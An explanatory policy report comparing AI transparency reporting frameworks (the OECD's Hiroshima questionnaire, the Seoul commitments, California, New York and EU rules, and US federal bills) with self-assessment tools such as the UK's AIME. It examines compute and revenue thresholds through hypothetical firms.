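# Transparency reporting frameworks for frontier AI developers, and how they differ from self-assessment tools

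## Transparency reporting and self-assessment: the two kinds of instrument

A transparency reporting framework is a set of questions or duties that specify what an AI developer should disclose to people outside the company. A self-assessment tool is a questionnaire that an organisation completes about its own practices, mainly for its own use. The two can look alike, since both cover who is responsible for AI risk and how staff deal with problems, but they differ in who reads the answers and what those readers can do about them.

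The main voluntary reporting framework is the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs for the G7. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require disclosure, and the European Union has a code of practice that model developers can sign to show they comply with its AI Act. The main self-assessment tool discussed here is AI Management Essentials (AIME), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) put out for consultation in November 2024.

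### Models, companies and documents

A foundation model is a large AI model that other companies can adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable of these. The safety commitments that companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), define frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so the threshold rises as models improve. The US state laws instead define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a number that stays the same until a legislature changes it.

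Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework, which the OECD (2026) launched in May 2026, distinguishes three roles. A model developer trains the model, an application developer builds a product on it, and a deployer uses the product. A bank with a customer-service chatbot is a deployer, even if it doesn't know which company developed the model. One company can have several roles.

DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024) defines an AI management system to include the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation makes decisions about developing and using AI. The term does not refer to software. A system card (or model card) is a developer's public document on one model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

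Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a standard. An audit examines whether an organisation does what it says or what the law requires, and it is independent when the auditor has no financial stake in the result. Neither AIME nor the Hiroshima framework provides certification.

### Four differences

| | Transparency reporting framework | Self-assessment tool |
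|---|---|---|
| Who fills it in | Model developers, under the state laws and the EU code; any developer or deployer of advanced AI that volunteers, under the Hiroshima framework | Any organisation that develops or uses AI, with small firms chiefly in mind |
| What it describes | An organisation, a model, or an event such as a safety incident | An organisation's internal processes, not its products |
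| Who sees the answers | The public, or for some matters only a public authority | The organisation's own staff and managers |
| What follows from a bad answer | Criticism and perhaps lost business; for a false or missing answer, removal from a public list or a legal penalty | A low rating and advice on what to fix |

In both kinds of instrument, an organisation describes itself, whether in a Hiroshima report or a completed AIME questionnaire. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation submitting a Hiroshima report comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not verify the substance of its answers.

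A "bad answer" can either describe a weak practice honestly or be false. A company that admits a weak practice in its Hiroshima report stays on the OECD's public list, and customers and critics can judge it for themselves. The OECD may remove a company that knowingly gave inaccurate information or whose conduct departs from what it reported. No one outside the organisation would catch a false answer in AIME. Honestly admitting a weakness makes the AIME exercise useful, because DSIT planned to turn the answer into a rating for that part of the questionnaire and a recommended action.

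Reporting frameworks also differ in what they cover. A system card describes one model, while a Hiroshima report describes a whole institution, including how it ranks risks, who can make decisions and which outsiders it consults. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "bird's-eye view". A Hiroshima report is therefore closer in subject to an AIME questionnaire than to a system card. Bogen and colleagues nonetheless treat internal documentation and public disclosure as separate activities. Internal records help staff find risks and choose remedies, whereas the public version usually has less detail and serves people who were not involved.

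### What each kind is for

The case for public reporting starts from how little outsiders can see. Users may not know, for example, that a product contains a foundation model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study that preceded the state's law, argues that policy should often favour disclosure to the public because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice the harm a technology does. Business customers have a narrower interest, and Bogen and colleagues expect them to use reports to compare how suppliers test their systems and handle incidents.

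Major developers still leave much undisclosed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them each year on what they publish. In the 2024 edition, the average score was 34% on training data, 31% on risk mitigation and 15% on the effects of models after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average across all subjects then fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

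*The California Report* gives three reasons governments want evidence: to check AI products before buying them, to judge whether companies' existing safety practices leave a need for new rules, and to direct limited enforcement resources where they matter. It cites the tobacco industry as a warning, since manufacturers publicly stressed uncertainty while their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. Evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was public by the 1950s, but the industry still managed to cast doubt on it, which is why the report pairs transparency with independent verification.

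Another purpose is to hold companies to their own promises. In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 of the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83.3%. On the promise to secure model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept the promise. The company may still have secured its weights, but without a reporting duty, outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

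The OECD (2026) adds the purpose of spreading good practice, as companies read one another's reports and copy what works. Bogen and colleagues hope that companies will also converge on shared terms and evaluation methods. Spreading good practice is the least demanding of the purposes, since a competitor can pick up an idea from a description that nobody has checked.

Disclosure can also do harm by helping attackers or revealing commercial secrets. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), a proposal for reporting on models that companies use in-house, concedes that developers may do no more than a published standard requires, and that openness about AI-assisted research could intensify the race between them. It suggests high-level public summaries, redaction, and secure audits for the sensitive parts as remedies.

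Self-assessment has the more modest aim of improving an organisation's internal processes. DSIT built AIME because firms told it that they struggled to navigate the growing number of AI standards. The tool condenses three prominent frameworks into multiple-choice questions, so that a start-up can see the strengths and weaknesses of its AI management and what to do next. Because no outsider reads the answers, a firm has little reason to flatter itself, but only its own candour prevents it from doing so.

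Public reporting can also help with some of this internal work. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications notes that companies in the first Hiroshima round told the OECD the exercise had helped them build skills and coordinate internally. Bogen and colleagues found that it could also help expose gaps and settle who was responsible for what. A completed AIME questionnaire, however, informs nobody outside the organisation until the organisation publishes it. DSIT presents the two instruments as complementary.

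### The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments

The G7 governments started the Hiroshima process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, as generative AI spread. On 30 October the leaders welcomed a code of conduct and called on developers to commit to it (G7 (2023)). The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary and sets out 11 actions:

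1. identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout development and deployment;
2. watch for vulnerabilities and misuse after release;
3. report publicly on what systems can and cannot do;
4. share information about risks and incidents;
5. adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management;
6. invest in security;
7. help users to recognise AI-generated content;
8. put research on safety and societal risks first;
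9. direct AI at problems such as climate change and global health;
10. develop and adopt technical standards;
11. protect personal data and intellectual property.

The third action includes a transparency report for every significant new release. The preamble also encourages organisations to set up internal "self-assessment mechanisms", so the 2023 text already contained both kinds of instrument.

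The code lacked any way to find out who followed it. The G7 had promised monitoring tools, and its ministers committed in the Trento Declaration of March 2024 to developing them with the OECD's help. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire between July and September 2024, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The finished framework opened on 7 February 2025.

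The Seoul commitments took another approach to disclosure. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed them (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu from China, and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework was to set out the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, the measures that would keep risk below them, and the steps the company would take if a model crossed one, including, in the extreme, not developing or deploying the model at all. The companies also promised to publicly explain any change in their approach and the reasons for it.

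### What became of the Seoul promises

Twenty companies eventually signed. By late 2025, twelve developers had published frameworks, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The other eight signatories fell short. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing similar, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also says that eight of the twenty broke the promise, including all three Chinese signatories. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped gathering evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

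The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that four companies with published frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text's central promise, not to deploy an unmanageable model, had no exception for competition.

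Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured such changes across the published frameworks. He compared 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions, then checked whether each company's own account of the revision would tell a reader what had changed. Of the changes he traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' accounts did not clearly identify 64% of material changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. 70% of weakenings were not clearly identified, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

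These figures call for caution because Zhu counted a commitment that moved in both directions as weakened, and his coding relied on AI models and his own review, with no second human coder. The practice also varies by company. Anthropic, for example, has published full marked-up comparisons for its more recent revisions. Even so, a gap of that size is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to explain changes publicly.

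The summits moved on to other subjects. In New Delhi in February 2026, AI companies made new voluntary commitments on understanding how people use AI in practice and on evaluating models in more languages, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026).

### Disclosure becomes a legal duty

A developer can simply stay out of a voluntary scheme. Of the nine large developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed a Hiroshima report by June 2026. Three of the other six are Chinese and so come from outside the G7, but Meta, xAI and Mistral had no such explanation. (Mistral had at least pledged, by the end of May 2026, to file under version 2.0.)

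Binding rules began to arrive in 2025. The EU's obligations for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August, and providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. California followed in September with Senate Bill 53, the first US state statute aimed at frontier model developers, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

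These rules give legal weight to the type of document that companies had promised in Seoul. California's law calls it a frontier AI framework and requires large frontier developers to publish one. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Signatories of the EU code must send each update to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models. Zhu points out that neither regime requires a company to list what it changed. A developer can therefore explain a revision and comply fully without saying which commitments it dropped, so readers have to compare the two versions to find them.

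## Which developers the reporting rules cover

The reporting rules cover very few companies. The US states determine who must report by combining the computing power that went into a model with the company's revenue, while the EU relies mainly on computing power. The Hiroshima framework is voluntary, but only organisations based in certain places may take part.

### Compute and revenue in the US states

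California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a foundation model using more than 10^26 simple arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total number of operations used in training is a rough measure of a model's scale. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new frontier model, but only the large ones must publish a frontier AI framework.

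A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so the rules can cover it before the model exists. A frontier developer is classed as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory therefore qualifies as a large frontier developer if its parent corporation has enough revenue. A frontier developer that first passes $500 million during 2027 becomes a large one in January 2028.

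The law covers a foundation model only if it used enough compute, was trained on broad data, was designed for general output, and can be adapted to many different tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences would probably fall outside the law however much compute it used, even though help with biological weapons is one of the catastrophic risks the law names.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same two thresholds. An amendment that the governor signed in March 2026 introduced them, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a company can't avoid it by having its offices elsewhere. Illinois uses the same two tiers.

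### The EU's lower line, and Korea's

The EU's main threshold is ten times lower than that of the US states. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk, meaning risk that could spread widely through the EU's economy or society. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that its model doesn't belong in this class. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class, based on factors such as its test results or number of users. In the US states, the threshold alone decides whether a model is covered.

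The rules also cover a much wider class of models below the systemic-risk tier. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Developers of these models have lighter duties, mostly documentation. A model's class does not depend on revenue.

The code of practice doesn't change which developers are covered. A developer that declines to sign it must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

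South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies its safety duties to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. These duties include reporting to the science ministry on risk management. The government set the threshold by decree, so it can change it without a new statute. Under the decree, coverage also depends on whether the system uses the most advanced technology and how seriously it could affect people's lives and rights.

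### Taking part by choice

The Hiroshima framework has no threshold for compute, revenue or staff. The OECD requires only that a participating organisation be based in an eligible jurisdiction, and it can remove an organisation from its list if it finds that this is not the case. New York's law and the EU's AI Act instead apply according to where the model is used, so a Chinese developer with customers in Paris has obligations under the AI Act whether or not it could file a Hiroshima report.

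Organisations can leave the framework as easily as they join it. The only consequence for one that stops filing is that it can be removed from the list after a year. As a result, the framework covers quite a narrow range of developers in practice, although it could apply to a very wide one. Meta and xAI, for example, were absent.

### Four firms

Four hypothetical firms illustrate how the rules overlap. Each is based in a jurisdiction eligible for the Hiroshima framework and does business in all three US states and in the EU.

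| Firm | Training compute and annual revenue | US state laws | EU AI Act | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3×10^26 operations; $20 billion | Large frontier developer | Model with systemic risk | May report |
| Birch | 2×10^26 operations; $80 million | Frontier developer | Model with systemic risk | May report |
| Cedar | 4×10^25 operations; $1 billion | Not covered | Model with systemic risk | May report |
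| Dogwood | 30 staff, building on Alder's model | Not covered | Not covered as a model developer | May report |

Alder is the kind of developer every legislature intended to cover. Cedar earns more than twelve times as much as Birch but has no reporting obligations in the three states, because revenue matters only for companies that have passed the compute threshold, and Cedar has not. EU rules, however, place Cedar's model in the same class as Alder's.

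Birch shows a weakness in the revenue test. California's statute describes large frontier developers as "well-resourced", but a start-up can have billions from investors while selling very little. Birch used two-thirds as much compute as Alder, so its model may well be about as dangerous. The EU would treat the two developers alike, but the state laws don't require Birch to publish a framework.

Firms like Dogwood are by far the most common, and no law discussed here requires them to report on the models they use. The AI Act has other rules for products, such as a requirement to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. Dogwood could volunteer for the Hiroshima framework as an application developer, but a firm of its size is more likely to choose a self-assessment tool such as AIME.

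### Building on someone else's model

Dogwood's position is less certain if it fine-tunes Alder's model by training it further on Dogwood's own examples. Suppose the fine-tuning takes 10^22 operations. California's definition of a frontier model counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so the total is 3.0001×10^26 operations and Dogwood's version is a frontier model.

"Frontier developer" has a separate definition. It covers someone who trains a frontier model, but only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. Dogwood used about a thirty-thousandth of the compute Alder used, so on the natural reading it is not a frontier developer. A lawyer could reply that the definition refers back to the technical specification for frontier models, which counts compute from the original training run. The natural reading is much stronger, because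 the lawyer's reading would make every customer that fine-tuned a frontier model a frontier developer, and the legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

The rules leave a gap when two companies each do part of a model's training. For example, one company might release a model trained with 6×10^25 operations, and another might download it and add 5×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning (training in which the model gets rewards for good answers). The total is 1.1×10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold, so the result is a frontier model. But neither company has used more than 10^26 operations itself, so on the natural reading the model has no frontier developer and nobody has to report on it.

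The EU's guidelines handle this case better. A company that modifies a model becomes responsible as its developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original's compute. In this case, a third is 2×10^25 operations, and the second company used well over that. For Dogwood, the threshold would be a third of Alder's compute, or 10^26 operations, which a 30-person firm would not reach by accident.

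### Why use a number at all?

Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much compute it will use, so it can tell whether a law with a compute threshold will apply and plan for it. A threshold based on what a model can do would be closer to the danger, but the developer would learn whether the law applied only after training and testing the model, and could dispute the tests. With a numeric threshold, small firms can also see that they have no duties without hiring a lawyer. Legislators from both US parties have made this argument. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, a Republican congressman, defends a bill with size tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

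Developers are better placed than outsiders to know whether the rules cover them. California's law requires a transparency report to include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. An outsider therefore can't use the report to check whether a company has passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Revenue is easier to verify, at least for companies listed on a stock exchange. New York will require large frontier developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners, which will give the regulator a list of the companies that accept they are covered.

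The more serious problem is that compute is only an approximate measure of danger, and the relation between them changes as better training methods let developers get the same abilities from less compute. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model as capable as Alder's would take 7.5×10^25 operations after two years, below the US states' threshold. After five years it would take about 9.4×10^24, below the threshold for the EU's presumption too. The model would be just as capable of helping someone build a weapon, and many more companies could afford to train it.

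In its findings, included in AGORA's text of the law, California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". For now, the law encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller models but doesn't require them to.

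As compute gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold starts to cover ordinary companies as well as frontier developers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, which would set the threshold at 10^25 operations. It would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", he wrote in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection is reasonable for any threshold that stays fixed for long. But raising the threshold to spare start-ups would also exempt more of the models that have become dangerous with less compute, so a single compute threshold can't both spare start-ups and cover those models.

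### Keeping the thresholds up to date

California's answer is a yearly review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It has to consider:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards;
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies;
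- whether a company can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it;
- how simple the test is to apply;
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

The last item shows that the legislature knew outsiders would struggle to check a compute figure. Reviewing the definition is sensible because the frontier keeps changing, but this review has two limits. The department can recommend changes but not make them, and the law tells it to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the largest training runs grow to 10^28 operations, that instruction favours a higher threshold, even if models trained with 10^26 have become no safer. The review is therefore better suited to exempting companies that have fallen behind than to covering small models that have become dangerous.

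New York's new oversight office will also be able to recommend updates in the reports it must produce from January 2028. The European Commission has more power than either state body because the AI Act allows it to raise or lower the 10^25 threshold itself, subject to objections from the European Parliament and the member states.

### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious proposals before Congress in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a company could face federal and state thresholds at once.

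The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed tiers, at least in the version that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the co-sponsors. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the 10^26 line for frontier developers and adds two higher tiers:

- A large frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million over the past 36 months and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time.
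- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion over the same period and has spent at least $10 billion.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it. The top tier would add continuous assessment by a government-licensed independent body.

Counting what a company spends as well as what it sells is an improvement on counting sales alone. The revenue threshold for the large tier is about $17 million a year, which Birch would easily pass, so it would rank as large if it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. Alder would rank as very large if it had spent $10 billion. Cedar would still stay out of both tiers because it never reaches 10^26 operations. A laboratory that spent $10 billion on a model for its own use and sold nothing would also stay in the lowest tier, because a company must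 meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up. That kind of laboratory should worry regulators more than Cedar does.

The July text is weaker on keeping up with the technology. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years and would have to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. But the under secretary could only raise the thresholds, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, because they let developers reach dangerous abilities with less compute.

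The bill's wording on fine-tuning is also looser than California's. Both count the original training run towards the total, but the bill's definition of a frontier developer omits the phrase about the compute that "the person has used". So Dogwood would have a harder time arguing that the bill did not cover it, although its budget would limit it to the lowest tier.

Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan has since revised the bill and that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the SAFE AI Act as covering "frontier labs" and gives no threshold or tiers by size. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A threshold matters more in a licensing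 scheme like that than in a reporting law, because a covered company can't release its model until the government agrees.

An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have excluded companies with revenue of $50 million or less even from the lower tier, whereas the state laws have no revenue minimum there, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. A forum post, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, says this tier would be almost empty anyway, because "basically everyone is either a 'large' or nothing". That is one writer's impression, not a count, but it is plausible for now, since few companies can pay for 10^26 operations without large revenue or a rich parent company. Cheaper compute would fill the lower tier with companies like Birch.

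A 2025 Senate bill would have the Department of Energy test any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

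## What the Hiroshima reporting framework asks and how a report is filed

Any organisation in an eligible country may file a Hiroshima report if it develops or uses advanced AI. OpenAI has filed one, and so has Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, so the questionnaire has to suit both. The OECD's first version, from February 2025, consisted almost entirely of open questions. Version 2.0, which replaced it on 28 May 2026, adds tick boxes and marks which questions suit which kind of organisation.

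### Filing a report

1. The organisation checks that its home country qualifies. The OECD accepts organisations from its own member countries, from members of the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that works with the OECD), and from other countries that have signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI.
2. Staff collect the answers. They can circulate a Word copy of the form, but they have to submit the final version through the OECD's website.
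3. The organisation selects its role: model developer, application developer, deployer or "other". It can select more than one, and it may also give its size.
4. It answers the questions by ticking boxes, writing descriptions and linking to public documents.
5. It submits the report and takes responsibility for its accuracy.
6. OECD staff check that the report is complete.
7. The OECD publishes the report in full on its website.
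8. The organisation updates the report a year later.

The eligibility rule covers many countries outside the G7. The Indian IT company Infosys was able to file in both 2025 and 2026 because India belongs to the Global Partnership, though not to the OECD.

The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) form takes three to four hours. That seems low for a large company, where lawyers and security staff will want to approve anything that becomes public. Version 2.0 invites organisations to state how much staff time and money they spend on compliance, so the OECD may soon have better figures.

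Organisations have to leave confidential information out of their answers because the OECD does not redact reports. It treats submission as confirmation that the text has the necessary internal approval. It also warns that a Hiroshima report doesn't count as compliance with any other framework, so a developer can't file one in place of the documents that California or the EU requires.

### Which of the pilot's rules still hold

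The OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the pilot of version 2.0 in early 2026, states the rules most fully. The OECD's publications since the launch differ from it on some points.

| | Rules for the pilot | Since the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge | The organisation is solely responsible for the accuracy of its answers |
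| Checks | Staff confirm that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has given working links | The OECD does not review, screen or verify content before publication |
| Publication | In full | In full, under the organisation's name |
| Updates | Compulsory, at least every 12 months | The OECD "invites" organisations to update once a year |

The two statements about checks can both be true. Checking for missing answers doesn't require reviewing content, and an online form can do it automatically. Opening each link is closer to reviewing content, so it is less certain that staff still do that.

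Version 1 ended with a box in which the organisation confirmed that its information was accurate. The downloadable copy of version 2.0 has no such box. This makes little practical difference because the new notice makes the organisation responsible for errors anyway, but a signed statement is slightly easier to use against someone who knowingly lied.

The yearly update rule appears to have softened. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, nine had not filed again by 19 November 2026, more than a year after their last reports. They include Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21. Their old reports are still on the OECD's website, but this doesn't prove that the OECD has dropped the rule, because the site also keeps the 2025 reports of companies that have filed again. Readers should check a report's date before relying on it.

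The pilot rules also let the OECD ask for supporting information that it would not publish, or for an extra submission between yearly reports. It could delist an organisation that failed to provide the extra submission in time. The newer notice mentions neither power. Both would be useful if, for example, a company had a serious incident a month after reporting that its controls worked well.

### Version 1 and why the OECD replaced it

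According to the G7, the 20 organisations that tested the first draft in 2024 included start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI. That draft, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), closely followed the text of the Hiroshima code. One question, for example, was how an organisation identified "the risks referenced in Action 1". After the pilot, the G7 wanted the OECD to shorten the text, compare it with other reporting frameworks to avoid duplication, build an online form, and create a brand for participants.

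The finished version 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* grouped 39 questions under seven themes. Most were broad, such as "How does your organization protect intellectual property, including copyright-protected content?" Organisations could answer at any length.

Some items combined several questions but gave only one text box for the answers. One asked whether the organisation used metrics to evaluate risk, whether a range of outsiders could report vulnerabilities and incidents to it, and whether it offered incentives for doing so. A company could write a page about its metrics and skip the other two questions, and a reader might not notice.

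Bogen and colleagues found that companies were unsure whether to describe one model or the whole organisation, and whether to write as a developer or a deployer. The resulting reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues recommended a mix of structured and open questions, with guidance for each role. By March, the OECD was inviting organisations to test a streamlined form, according to its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026).

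Organisations from seven countries took part in this second pilot, including model developers, application developers and deployers, and individual experts also commented (OECD, 2026). The OECD wanted more small and medium-sized firms to report. Of the first 24 organisations to file under version 1, 18 had at least 250 employees.

### What version 2.0 asks

The new form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, keeps the seven sections but has 31 numbered questions.

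| Section | Questions in version 1 | Questions in version 2.0 | Example from version 2.0, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 6 | Do you receive reports of risks and incidents from outsiders, or share your own? |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | 8 | What security measures do you use when testing AI systems? |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | 6 | How do you provide information about the sources of your training data? |
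| Governance and incident management | 8 | 5 | Which bodies or roles, such as the board, help to govern AI risk? |
| Content authentication | 2 | 2 | How can users tell that they are dealing with an AI system? |
| Research and investment | 4 | 2 | Do you invest in research on safety, security or explainability? |
| Human and global interests | 4 | 2 | Do you pursue AI projects that benefit the public? |

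The form has 31 questions, down from 39, but it is longer than that suggests because the questions have 43 lettered follow-ups in total. But many of these need only a tick, and others apply only to organisations that answered yes to the main question.

On risk thresholds, version 1 asked only how an organisation classified risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Question 1A now asks how it defines "thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, may be considered 'unreasonable'". A note explains that a threshold can depend on what a model can do, as in the Seoul commitments, or on how serious, widespread and reversible the harm would be. An organisation without formal thresholds may instead describe how it makes decisions about severe risks. This option is sensible for a bank with a chatbot, but it also lets a frontier developer answer without stating plainly that it has no thresholds.

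Question 2.A, on the decision to deploy a model or system, asks "who has decision authority", what evidence they need, who has to sign off and which safeguards must be in place. Version 1 asked how testing showed that a system was fit to leave development, which a company could answer without naming anyone able to stop a release. The question about decision-making authority, which Bogen and colleagues had suggested, is probably the most valuable addition to the form.

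AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision, did not appear in version 1 at all. A post on the OECD's website had called for the framework to cover them, along with safety thresholds. Question 14 now asks whether the organisation develops or deploys "systems that can autonomously plan/act or use tools". If so, it ticks the types of control it applies:

- limits on what an agent can do, such as which tools it may use;
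- human approval for sensitive actions, or a way to interrupt the agent;
- monitoring for unusual behaviour;
- logs of the agent's actions.

The list also includes "Not currently implemented", so an organisation can admit a gap by ticking one box. Other questions cover risks from several agents interacting, and whether users learn that an AI system is acting on their behalf, such as when it makes a purchase.

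Two additions come from the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in New Delhi in February 2026. Question 20 asks whether an organisation publishes anonymised, aggregated statistics on how people use its AI. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, says that commitment is meant to give policymakers evidence about jobs, skills and productivity. The other addition is a tick box in question 2 for testing AI in different languages and cultures. The form came out only three months after the companies made these commitments, and it offers a way to see who is keeping them.

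Version 2.0 replaces version 1's research topics of "bias and disinformation" and fairness with "data quality and representativeness" and "information integrity". The new topics overlap with the old ones but are not the same. For example, a company can have representative data and a biased model. Anyone following a company's work on bias from 2025 to 2026 will have to look for it in the written answers.

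### How much the role labels help

Symbols next to each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for. The OECD recommends 22 of the 31 questions for deployers, leaving out, for example, how they protect copyright. It recommends 30 each for model developers and application developers. Only the question about sources of training data is for model developers alone. The only question not recommended for model developers is about telling users that they are dealing with AI.

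The labels therefore give little help to a firm like Dogwood, the hypothetical 30-person company that builds on Alder's model, because an application developer can ignore only one question. The answer options help more. In the cybersecurity questions, Dogwood can tick a box to say that its contract leaves these responsibilities to the model or infrastructure provider, and many other questions offer "Not applicable".

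Companies that already comply with EU rules can reuse some of their work. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French organisation, compared version 2.0 with the AI Act and the EU code of practice. It found that 80% of the questions concern matters the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those align strongly or partly with the EU requirements, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. That is about 46% of the whole form, so a signatory of the EU code would still have to write a good deal of new material.

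### The same answer in both formats

Both versions ask which practices an organisation uses to identify and evaluate risks. Suppose that Birch, the hypothetical start-up with a frontier model and $80 million in revenue, gave this answer under version 1:

> Before each release, four of our engineers spend two weeks trying to get the model to help with biological weapons or hacking. For our latest model we also hired an outside firm for ten days. Its testers had the same access as our customers and found 11 ways around our safeguards. We fixed nine before launch.

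Under version 2.0, Birch ticks "Internal red teaming" and "Independent third-party red teaming". Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Alder, the much larger developer, ticks the same two boxes, even though it gives outside testers three months with a copy of the model that has no safeguards and delays its launch until it has fixed everything they find.

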